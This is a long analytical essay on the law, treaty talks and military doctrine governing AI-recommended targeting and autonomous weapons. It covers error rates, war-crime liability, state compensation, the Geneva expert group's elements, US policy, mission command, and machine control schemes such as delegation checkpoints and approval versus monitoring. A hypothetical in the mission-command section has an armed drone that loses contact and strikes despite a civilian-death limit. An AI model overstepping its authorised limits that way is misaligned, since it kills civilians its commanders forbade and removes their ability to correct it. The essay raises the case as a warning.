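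Whether a commander can reasonably rely on software with a given error rate depends partly on whether there is time to check its results. Suppose that, in the current conditions, 90 of every 100 vehicles the software identifies as launchers are launchers and the other ten are harmless. A drone could take a second look within ten minutes, which would expose eight of the ten mistakes without wrongly clearing any launcher. A commander who waited would attack 92 vehicles, two of them harmless. If a launcher is about to fire into a market, ten minutes is too long, and it may be reasonable to rely on the software alone. If the vehicle is parked for the night, relying on the software alone is hard to defend, because a short delay would prevent most of the mistakes. Some error rates are too high even in an emergency. If only 27% of the people on a list are combatants, as in the earlier screening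 example, the list cannot justify attacking anyone on it without more evidence.

A scenario in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, shows how little an officer may be able to work out in practice about what the law demands. An ally's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94, and the Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide. She has never met the people who built the target file. Her legal officer has 30 seconds to tell her whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. Australia's standard applies, but the country has not published one for targets that AI recommends.

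The article suggests five questions for the legal officer. The first and best is whether the evidence shows a lawful target independently of the AI. The others concern the expected harm, the origin of the data, Australia's rules of engagement, and what the legal officer would ask with ten more seconds. Thirty seconds allows six seconds per question, which is enough only if someone prepared the answers beforehand. A commander who cannot answer the first question should normally refuse unless waiting would lead to deaths.

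### When does a mistake become a war crime?

A commander can break these rules without committing a crime. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know it will follow "in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have taken that phrase to mean virtual certainty. For a disproportionate attack, the attacker must also know that the civilian harm will be "clearly" excessive, a higher bar than the Protocol sets.

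The dispute is about recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The judges in Galić's case held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the ICC's general rule excludes it. Kolomeitz (2023) calls this the "banishment" of recklessness from the statute. An officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds, knowing that one in ten such targets is wrong, may well be reckless. But a 10% chance of error is far from virtual certainty, so for any single strike she probably lacks the intent the ICC requires.

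The position is different over a whole campaign because the risk of error accumulates. If each strike has an independent 10% chance of hitting the wrong person, the chance of at least one wrongful strike after n strikes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after ten strikes and 99.5% after fifty. Amoroso and colleagues rely on this kind of certainty when they argue that the individuals involved may be guilty of war crimes. Yet every general who runs a long bombing campaign knows that some strikes will be mistaken, with or without AI, and the law does not treat all of these generals as criminals. The charge is more persuasive against a commander who could easily have lowered the error rate and chose not to, although even that seems closer to recklessness than to intent.

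Past mistakes suggest few such cases would reach a court. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American officials had wrongly identified as a Yugoslav arms agency. The committee that reviewed the campaign did not blame the aircrew, who had been given the wrong target, or the senior leaders, who had received wrong information from another agency. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members but charged none of them with a crime, because it found they had not known they were attacking a hospital. A commander who trusted faulty software could make the same defence, unless she had ignored warnings about the software.

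### Why a machine is not a subordinate

Prosecutors who cannot prove that a commander intended a crime may turn to command responsibility. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* (Public.Law) makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if three conditions hold. The crimes must result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The commander must have known of the crimes or, in the circumstances, "should have known". The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.

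"Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, so some lawyers have proposed treating an autonomous weapon as the commander's subordinate. In an earlier article, Tsagourias and Buchan pointed out that a commander can direct, restrict, replace or withdraw such a weapon, much as she can a soldier. Spadaro (2023) replies in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that commanders can do this with every weapon, including missiles, which are not considered subordinates. Effective control is a relationship between people. In the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whom appeal judges later acquitted, the ICC looked for signs of such control, including the power to discipline, promote and investigate members of a force. A commander has none of these powers over a drone. She also cannot punish it or hand it over for trial, so she could not carry out two of the duties that Article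 28 assumes she has.

The doctrine also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine cannot have the guilty mind that a war crime requires. Tsagourias and Buchan compare the machine to a soldier with an excuse, such as a mental disorder, whose superior may still be liable. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptions for people who can normally form intent, which a machine never can. Spadaro seems right, because extending the doctrine to machines would punish the commander for a crime that nobody committed.

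Article 28 of the ICC's Rome Statute still applies when people use AI to commit crimes, but it leaves a troubling gap when they use it carelessly. Suppose a colonel knows that her analysts approve the software's targets without looking at the evidence. The analysts trust the software and do not intend to attack civilians, so they commit no war crime under the statute. Because they have committed no crime, the colonel is not liable for failing to prevent one, even though she knew what they were doing.

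A court could close part of this gap by holding the colonel directly responsible, if prosecutors could prove that she meant civilians to die or was virtually certain that they would. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that the theory of command responsibility will have to change. In the meantime, military discipline offers a simpler remedy, because many armies can punish officers for neglecting their duties without proving intent. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that commanders often lack technical expertise. That may excuse a commander for misunderstanding one result, but not for deploying a system without asking anyone how often it fails.

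### Making the state pay

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict must pay compensation if it breaks the rules and the case demands it. This applies whether a soldier or a program chose the target, so state responsibility fits AI far better than criminal law does.

Enforcement is weak because states are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts over what their armies do in war. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2012, when it ruled that Italian courts should not have allowed claims against Germany for Nazi crimes. Compensation therefore depends mainly on politics. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid China $28 million for the embassy and $4.5 million for the victims and their families, but few bereaved families have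 a government with as much influence as China's.

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons. A tort is a wrong for which the law makes someone pay compensation without proof of a crime. Crootof reasoned that an autonomous weapon may destroy a village even though nobody intended a violation or acted recklessly, and that no individual can then be held directly liable. Making states liable would follow the example of modern accident law, which developed to deal with injuries caused by industrial machines. Victims would be compensated without having to prove that an individual was to blame, and states would have a financial reason to buy safer weapons.

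The proposal depends on states consenting to a body that can order them to pay, and those that use the most autonomous weapons have the least reason to agree. Limiting it to autonomous weapons would also let a state avoid paying by having a person spend a few seconds approving a strike, which would make the strike a human decision in law without making it safer. Liability would be harder to evade if it depended on the violation and not on how autonomous the weapon was.

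### Is existing law enough?

Those who think existing law is sufficient begin with the fact that it binds people. Spadaro quotes the US military's law of war manual, under which rules on matters such as proportionality impose obligations on persons and not on weapons. The advantage is that a commander cannot excuse an unlawful attack by saying that the machine chose it, and states need not write a new code for each invention. Amoroso and colleagues go further and argue that existing law can be read as requiring meaningful human control, even over systems that only give advice.

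Critics reply that the law specifies who must exercise judgement but not how much. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls the framework "contested and incomplete". Official policies do little to complete it. The Cove's comparison shows that the United States requires "appropriate" human judgement, the United Kingdom "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An officer could not determine from these phrases whether a 20-second review is lawful.

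The law clearly requires people to verify targets and weigh civilian harm, and a review that could not catch a known type of error fails to meet Article 57 on any reasonable reading. However, lawyers can defend very different amounts of care between such a review and a thorough investigation. Courts could narrow this range case by case, but targeting mistakes rarely come to trial, and states keep most weapon reviews secret. Armies can set minimum checks in their own orders without waiting for courts to rule.

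### Writing down each delegation

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture in November 2026 as one way to make such orders binding on machines. The architecture builds on an old common law rule that a delegate may not delegate further unless the person who appointed them authorises it. The rule protects that person's choice of whose judgement to rely on, so it does not cover purely routine acts. For example, a general may let anyone calculate a bomb's path, but may not pass on the decision about whether expected deaths are excessive if the minister has entrusted it to the general personally.

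Software is not an agent in the legal sense, so the rule does not apply to it directly. But the reason for the rule applies even more strongly, because one AI agent can create others faster than any officer could approve them. The proposal therefore requires permission in advance and lets authority only shrink as it passes down. In an invented example, the limits might look like this:

| Who holds the authority | Most civilian deaths expected per strike | Other limits |
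|---|---|---|
| General | 10 | The whole front |
| Brigade commander | 3 | One district |
| Program controlling four drones | 0 | Unmanned launchers, one valley, two hours |
| Each drone | 0 | The same targets and time, one part of the valley |

The army would first register each system and tie it to a responsible officer. Planners would write the rules of engagement and the mission plan partly as conditions that a computer can check. A separate checkpoint would test each act against those conditions beforehand and could allow it, block it or refer it to a named person. If the brigade commander tried to give the program a limit of five deaths, the checkpoint would block this because her own limit is three. If the general withdrew the program's authority, all four drones would lose theirs too. A drone out of contact would lose its authority when it left the valley or the two hours ran out,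 which helps commanders meet their duty to cancel attacks. Commanders could also require two officers to approve certain attacks.

This would add information missing from ordinary strike logs. In the bakery case, the record would begin with the decision to send the software into the town. A condition limiting the software to open country would have blocked the attack, but only if someone had written it. The proposal acknowledges that anything the drafters leave out remains uncontrolled.

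The limits in the table also do not determine whether a strike is lawful. An attack expected to kill two civilians is within the brigade commander's limit but is still unlawful if the target has very little military value. *Law at the Speed of AI* leaves distinction and proportionality to the commander and legal officer, and still requires an Article 36 review. The system cannot make officers think about each case, but it can narrow the machine's permissions or require a second approver if too many cases reach one officer.

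The proposal's worked military example is an unarmed search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, where rules such as boundaries and time limits are easy to check. Choosing targets in a town would be a much harder test. The proposal's claims about preventing failures rest on its design, and simulations comparing the harm done by AI agents with and without the system are still under way. An army could adopt the simplest part now by recording who authorised each system and where, for how long and against what it may be used. No one below the person who authorised it would be able to widen those limits.

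## What new rules are states making?

Because an army's limits on its own machines don't bind its enemies or allies, states have spent more than a decade discussing common rules for autonomous weapons. They do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members held three expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025) recalled. The last phrase let states take part whether they wanted a treaty or only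 a political declaration. The group agreed on the elements on 5 September 2026, but they are not binding.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The elements cover weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by their operator. According to the United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said on the last day that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. A weapon is autonomous if people give it only a category of targets and it picks which ones to attack. The definition excludes attacks on a specific target or group, such as a particular formation, chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack.

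Whether a missile counts as autonomous can therefore depend on how it is used. A US statement to the group, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), gives the example of a hypothetical missile that can recognise tanks. In US terms, the missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find tanks by itself.

Ireland and Brazil thought the exception for chosen targets left a loophole. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Just Security's example of a drone swarm sent against tanks that have since scattered illustrates this problem. In den Bosch explains who must choose the group, but not how long that choice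 remains valid.

### Control and human judgement

The elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law of armed conflict. People may exercise this control directly or indirectly. Earlier drafts said "human judgement and control", and the change mattered to several governments. In the United Nations transcript of the debate, Israel objected that the older phrase suggested a person had to control the weapon continuously. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully once the system is running.

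The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and wants a treaty, partly agreed. It told the group that existing law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in each attack, as officers do when they clear the area where an anti-rocket gun will fire.

The main disagreement was over which limits should be compulsory. The ICRC considered the proposed measures a minimum for every autonomous weapon, although their details could vary. Canada replied that the right measures depend on the context and that states need not apply all of them. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

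An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described these measures. It said states should limit what types of target a weapon could attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. They should also ensure that someone could deactivate it in time, and that it could not significantly change its mission's limits without a person's involvement.

Much of the detail disappeared before the group adopted the final version. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. At a meeting on 8 September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*,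 France listed other missing elements, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on weapons that change their own mission parameters. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to discuss modifications.

The cuts weaken the requirement for judgement, because a commander can't judge what an unpredictable weapon will do. They don't remove it entirely; In den Bosch told the same meeting that people must still be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect from it. But states interpret even the remaining words differently. Türkiye put on record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

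### What the elements would prohibit

The prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The December 2025 draft banned the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that otherwise cannot be used lawfully. It also banned the use of any autonomous weapon when people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Human Rights Watch confirms that the final version restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war.

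Under the draft, states were also not to make, acquire or transfer weapons they could not use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. In den Bosch removed this paragraph two days before the end. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties states already have.

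The July draft also omits two rules that would go beyond existing law. In a comment on the draft, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a serious risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also wanted to restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. Other objects are lawful targets only because of how an army uses them, and that use can end before the weapon arrives, as when a civilian bus stops carrying soldiers.

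These rules would allow much of what armies already do. In a separate position paper, the ICRC (2026) says that armies use autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, but warns that they are loosening these limits. The ban's drawback is that it would apply even if a machine proved better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, so anyone persuaded by Heller's outcome-based argument should oppose it. Russia's position is close to Heller's. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could have large humanitarian advantages.

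### Two more years of talks

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, a majority. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted members to give themselves one year to negotiate a protocol, according to a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the CCW's Review Conference began in Geneva on 16 November.

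The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. The Turkish news site Anews reports that they are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding. Procedural disputes prevented the conference from formally reviewing the convention and its existing protocols.

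Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states supporting the treaty at the conference, while Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, puts the number at around 100 and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In September, Russia argued that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States asked for several more years of work, with more sessions and with subgroups for legal and technical questions.

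The new mandate is a small step forward, since the experts now have to develop an instrument rather than just its elements. But its focus on applying existing law may make it harder to add the two rules that the ICRC says are missing. A single state can also still block a binding protocol in 2028. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the outstanding issues, and after the conference the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity.

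The ICRC also urged governments to act on a resolution that the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, had approved in October. According to a second report by Anews, the ICRC described the resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. An instrument need not be binding, so those states do not necessarily all want a treaty. The General Assembly has 193 members, so the number is not directly comparable with the 95 or 100 in Geneva.

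Treaty supporters could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, which can decide by vote. In the 1990s, states that wanted a complete ban on landmines similarly negotiated one outside the CCW. Most of the world's governments joined the resulting 1997 treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise have stronger terms than a CCW agreement but not apply to the armies that use the most of these weapons.

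### The US defence bill

The US Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted more detailed rules than the diplomats in Geneva. The rules are in its version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The committee kept the Pentagon's existing standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and listed what weapons must have to meet it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), human operators must be able to supervise the systems, intervene and shut them down. The systems must also have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give their controllers enough data to monitor them, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

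The Pentagon would have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in an incident repository. Anyone investigating a bad strike could then compare it with the system's wider record. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not forbid AI from helping to select nuclear targets.

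The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. It also gave the job of checking that the systems work in realistic conditions to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. After a cut that large, the office would struggle to test more systems more thoroughly.

The committee's text will become law only if both houses pass the same version and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. The bill was not yet final on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for Congress to include strong safeguards in it.

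### One drone over a town

Campaigners have long demanded "meaningful human control", but the phrase does not appear in the December 2025 draft. Human Rights Watch (2016) says such control guarantees that human perception and judgement inform the decision to use lethal force "in a specific instance". The US standard requires human judgement over the use of force, but does not explicitly require a separate judgement for each attack.

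Suppose the brigade in the invented example, still under rocket fire, sends an armed drone over the town for two hours with orders to destroy any rocket launcher it finds. The standards would demand different things:

| Situation | Meaningful human control (Human Rights Watch) | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The US standard with the Senate committee's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone finds a truck that looks like a launcher | A person assesses this truck and decides | The drone may attack if the commander reasonably approved such attacks in advance | The same, but an operator must be able to watch and stop it |
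| Jamming cuts the radio link | The drone holds fire | No fixed rule | The drone must have a fail-safe, but jamming may prevent manual control |
| Investigators ask why it attacked | Someone can explain the choice of this truck | The commander can explain the choice of mission | Records show the data and logic behind the choice of truck |

The difference could lead to deaths. Suppose the drone sees 400 ordinary vehicles in two hours and mistakes 0.5% of them for launchers. If it has enough missiles, it will attack two harmless vehicles on average. Halving the time reduces the average to one, if traffic is steady. Allowing only one attack limits the mistakes to one at most. But if there is only one launcher in the town, that attack is still more likely to hit a harmless vehicle than the launcher.

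Under the US standard, one commander could decide that setting the area, time and type of target was enough, while another could insist on approving each attack. This flexibility is useful for rocket defence, where requiring a separate human decision for each attack would make the gun useless. In a town, it means that civilians' safety depends on which commander is in charge. The standard does not explicitly require a commander to ask about the 0.5% error rate, although one who had never asked could hardly claim to have used appropriate judgement.

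The ICRC's approach lies between the two. It would require firm limits on where, when and against what the drone could act, but not a person's approval of each attack. The ICRC proposes restricting targets to those that are military by nature, so the drone could attack a purpose-built launcher but not a farm truck with rockets under a tarpaulin, which is a military target only by use. The brigade would need a person to decide on each strike against such a truck, and some rocket crews would escape during the delay.

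### Advice falls outside the rules

In the original strike on the truck beside the bakery, software proposed the target and a commander approved it. The Geneva definition does not cover this strike, because a person chose the specific target and the software cannot fire anything. Sari (2026) quotes an earlier version of the definition that also requires a combination of weapons and other technology able to engage a target. The Pentagon's standard also concerns weapons with autonomous functions, so it does not apply to a separate program that only proposes targets.

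The drone would therefore face stricter rules than the software that selected the truck, even if the drone's operators knew more about their target. The Geneva definition would also leave out Lavender and Maven, based on how people have described their use in Gaza and Iran. A government could escape the definition, as it could escape Crootof's liability proposal, by adding a hasty human approval.

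The December 2025 draft asked states to reduce automation bias in the use of autonomous weapons, but not in the use of advisory systems, where it matters most. In its statement *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the United States had already raised the underlying question of when a decision-maker may lawfully rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective. The elements do not answer this question for software that only gives advice.

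The Senate committee's text might reach further because it covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. If its final definitions included programs such as Maven, its requirement to keep target-selection records could help investigators establish whether the software recommended the Minab school as a target and what data it used. If the definitions covered only weapons, the Pentagon would have no new duty to keep those records.

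States have a practical reason not to regulate all advisory software like a weapon, because armies also use it to draw maps, translate messages and plan fuel deliveries. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates particular people or places for attack. It could require that whoever approves a strike first sees the main evidence against each target and any warnings about it, and has enough time to check them.

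## How is military doctrine changing?

Armies can regulate advisory software without waiting for a treaty, because they write their own doctrine, the official guidance on how a force plans, commands and fights. The law already forbids a commander to attack if she expects excessive civilian harm, and engineers can tell her how often the software is wrong. She also needs to know whether a strike in a town is her decision or the general's, how much evidence to require first, and what to do if she can't reach her superior. Doctrine gives default answers to these questions so that officers who have never met will act in roughly the same way, though they may depart from it if they have a good reason.

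### Can a machine follow mission command?

Mission command began in the Prussian army in the nineteenth century and is now NATO's command philosophy. Devitt mentions Goose Green, in the Falklands War of 1982, as an example of what can happen without it. British forces there came close to disaster while following a detailed, phased plan.

The doctrine assumes that the subordinate is a person. In 2020 the American analyst Robert Bunker assessed which of its principles armed robots could follow. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) revised his conclusions in *Meaningful Human Command*, which has the same main title as Devitt's paper.

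| Principle | What it asks of a subordinate | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Rely on the commander, who relies on the subordinate | No | No |
| Shared understanding | See the problem as the commander does | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | Work towards a stated purpose and end state | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Achieve a result by a method of one's own | Yes and no | Yes |
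| Disciplined initiative | Act without new orders, within limits | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Act despite a known risk | Yes | Yes |

The lack of mutual trust may matter less than it seems. A lieutenant uses her initiative partly because she trusts her commander to support her if a reasonable decision goes wrong. A machine has no career to protect, so it doesn't need that support. The commander still needs confidence in the machine. She can gain it from tests and exercises, but she could also gain it for bad reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its training. The soldiers might mistake this for loyalty and treat the vehicle like a military dog.

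It is doubtful that a machine can accept risk, because it has nothing to lose. It can calculate that a route carries a 10% risk of attack, but the commander accepts that risk on behalf of whoever is on board.

Intent is the hardest part because a short order leaves much unstated. A lieutenant told to stop the rockets knows the order doesn't permit her to destroy the street they come from. Current language models can often fill such gaps, but an army would have to test how reliably they do so in battle. Hepworth and colleagues base their more favourable verdicts largely on recent advances in AI and on a fictional rescue. The story can make the idea clearer, but it isn't evidence that real machines would behave as well as the fictional one.

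### The rescue vehicle and the fallen tree

In the story, an explosion leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander turns to an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly hidden one off the road, and a slow, well-hidden one over steep terrain. The commander chooses the partly hidden route and tells the vehicle, in ordinary speech, to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

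The vehicle repeats the order back and sets off. It raises more dust than expected, so it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2% to 3% to the journey, which is within its limit, and it reports the change. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track, and going round would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The link returns when the vehicle is partway round, and the commander approves.

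If the journey was meant to take 40 minutes, the limit allowed two extra minutes and the detour added 2 minutes 48 seconds. Waiting for a signal could easily have delayed the vehicle by more than the extra 48 seconds, so its choice was sensible. Hepworth and colleagues compare it to what a good human subordinate would do.

But that case is easy, because the vehicle was acting to help the person most affected by its decision, and the commander could have turned it round once the link returned. Suppose instead that an armed drone has orders to destroy rocket launchers in a valley, but only where it expects no civilian deaths. It loses its link and finds a launcher beside a farmhouse, where it expects a strike to kill one civilian. If it reasons as the rescue vehicle did, it will conclude that its purpose is clear, that nobody is available to ask, and that the limit on civilian deaths prevents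 it from achieving that purpose. It will then fire, and the commander will not be able to undo the strike when the link returns.

Directive 3000.09 is stricter about weapons, which must complete an attack within limits of time and place that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. If they can't, they must break off or get further input from an operator. The delegation scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* likewise never gives a machine more authority because it has lost contact. Mission command can still work under such rules if each order states which limits the machine may exceed. An order can usually let the machine exceed a planned journey time, but should not let it exceed a limit on civilian deaths.

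Hepworth and colleagues present their approach as a replacement for meaningful human control, which they define as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. They object that such control depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam and sacrifices the machine's speed. This is a fair criticism of rules that require constant supervision, but it does not apply to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version of meaningful human control, which does not require a continuous link.

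### Orders written in advance

The advance control directive that Devitt proposed in 2023 limits a machine to the actions its commander has authorised. For example, a fallen tree would stop a rescue vehicle unless someone had planned for a blocked track and a lost signal. A machine that follows such a directive is more predictable than one that interprets its commander's purpose, but it copes less well with surprises.

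A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would write the directive. It would describe the machine, the terrain and weather it can handle, and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's aims and attitude to risk, and divide responsibility between the commander and the manufacturer. Other parts would cover safety, the recovery of damaged machines and the records investigators would need.

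The team would also have to plan for inaction. Devitt asks whether an unmanned vessel should help a stranded boat if doing so would reveal the vessel's position. A naval officer would recognise this dilemma at once, but the vessel might sail past unless someone had planned for the situation months earlier.

Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that advance care directives, her medical model, often fail to improve the outcomes that matter to patients, because illnesses develop in ways nobody discussed beforehand. She replies that armies can restrict machines to functions people can plan for. That is plausible for one of her examples, a torpedo sent to disable a ship, but much less plausible for a drone that looks for launchers in a town where families move every night.

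The directives would also require a lot of reading. Devitt suggests that senior commanders should understand the directive for every system under them. If a brigade had 30 kinds of system and each directive ran to 20 pages, its commander would have 600 pages to understand. Devitt would therefore give senior leaders a summary of the main decision points. In the bakery case, information about the software's poor record in towns would be useful only if that summary included it.

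### When the general can see everything

The same technology could also undermine mission command by drawing decisions upwards. Hepworth and colleagues expect the growing volume of data to push armies towards decentralisation, but history gives some reason to doubt this. In Vietnam, senior American officers circled above battles in helicopters and directed small units by radio. In 2009 the political scientist P. W. Singer described a four-star general who watched drone video for two hours and personally chose the size of bomb to drop.

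Generals have had to delegate partly because they lack the time to make every decision themselves. If ten brigades each make 30 strike decisions a day, and each decision takes ten minutes, a general would need 50 hours to make one day's decisions. If software reduced each case to a one-minute summary, the general would need only five hours and might be tempted to make the decisions instead of the brigades.

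The general would then have more formal authority but not necessarily more real authority, because software would have chosen what went into every summary. The officers who knew the town would no longer decide. Centralised software also makes it easy to change the threshold for every brigade at once, without going through ten colonels who might question the change.

Centralisation is sometimes right. Armies already leave decisions on strikes expected to kill many civilians to senior leaders, and one general decides more consistently than ten brigade commanders. Centralisation makes most sense for rare decisions with political consequences, such as a strike near a neutral country's border. For routine strikes, doctrine could require any superior who takes over a decision to look at the same evidence as the officer on the spot.

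Junior officers could lose authority to machines below them and generals above them, and some may resist. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed robots than in teams where a machine gave the directions.

### American policy in 2026

In January 2023, the US Department of Defense replaced its 2012 rules on autonomous weapons with the present Directive 3000.09, which is binding policy rather than doctrine. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 pages to 24. It gained ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

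Policy since then has put more emphasis on speed. A January 2026 Pentagon memorandum announced that the department would become an "AI-first" force, as described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The memorandum treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using AI that does not quite do what people want. It set no new standard for human judgement, so the directive's "appropriate levels" rule stayed in force.

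The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and reported the results in October 2026. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The principles were also issued as a memorandum, which is not binding.

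The targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes furthest towards changing who decides, because it foresees AI starting actions while people monitor. According to another passage, quoted by Bloomberg News, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war.

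These passages come from a new chapter on the future, so they are a forecast and not permission to use such systems now. But officers train for the future that doctrine describes, and officials buy equipment for it. An "action" could be as minor as turning a camera, but if the term includes strikes, the change affects what happens when nobody has time to review a strike.

Suppose software proposes 100 strikes, 90 on launchers and 10 on harmless trucks. An officer has time to examine 40 of them, including four on harmless trucks, and she spots all four.

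| Rule | Launchers hit | Harmless trucks hit | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike without her approval | 36 | 0 | 54 |
| AI strikes unless she objects | 90 | 6 | 0 |
| She approves all 100 without looking | 90 | 10 | 0 |

The officer judges equally well under the first two rules, but the 60 cases she never reaches end without a strike under the first rule (approval) and with one under the second (monitoring). Monitoring therefore suits rocket defence, and approval suits strikes on trucks in a town, as long as her superiors don't push her into the situation in the third row.

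### The missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews suit a fast-changing technology, but they also give each administration a regular opportunity to loosen the rules.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. Commanders and agency heads stay accountable for how people use AI. According to the introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, this leaves accountability with the military rather than with outside regulators.

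The order does not mention human judgement, and it mentions human oversight only once, where it says that competitors show little regard for it. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. This is weaker than requiring judgement before an attack, because a commander who stops a drone only after its first wrongful strike has still taken corrective action.

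The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may still have met the deadline, since it approved the April targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the June order also calls for a classified annex. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, so people outside the government can't tell whether the standard of human judgement has changed.

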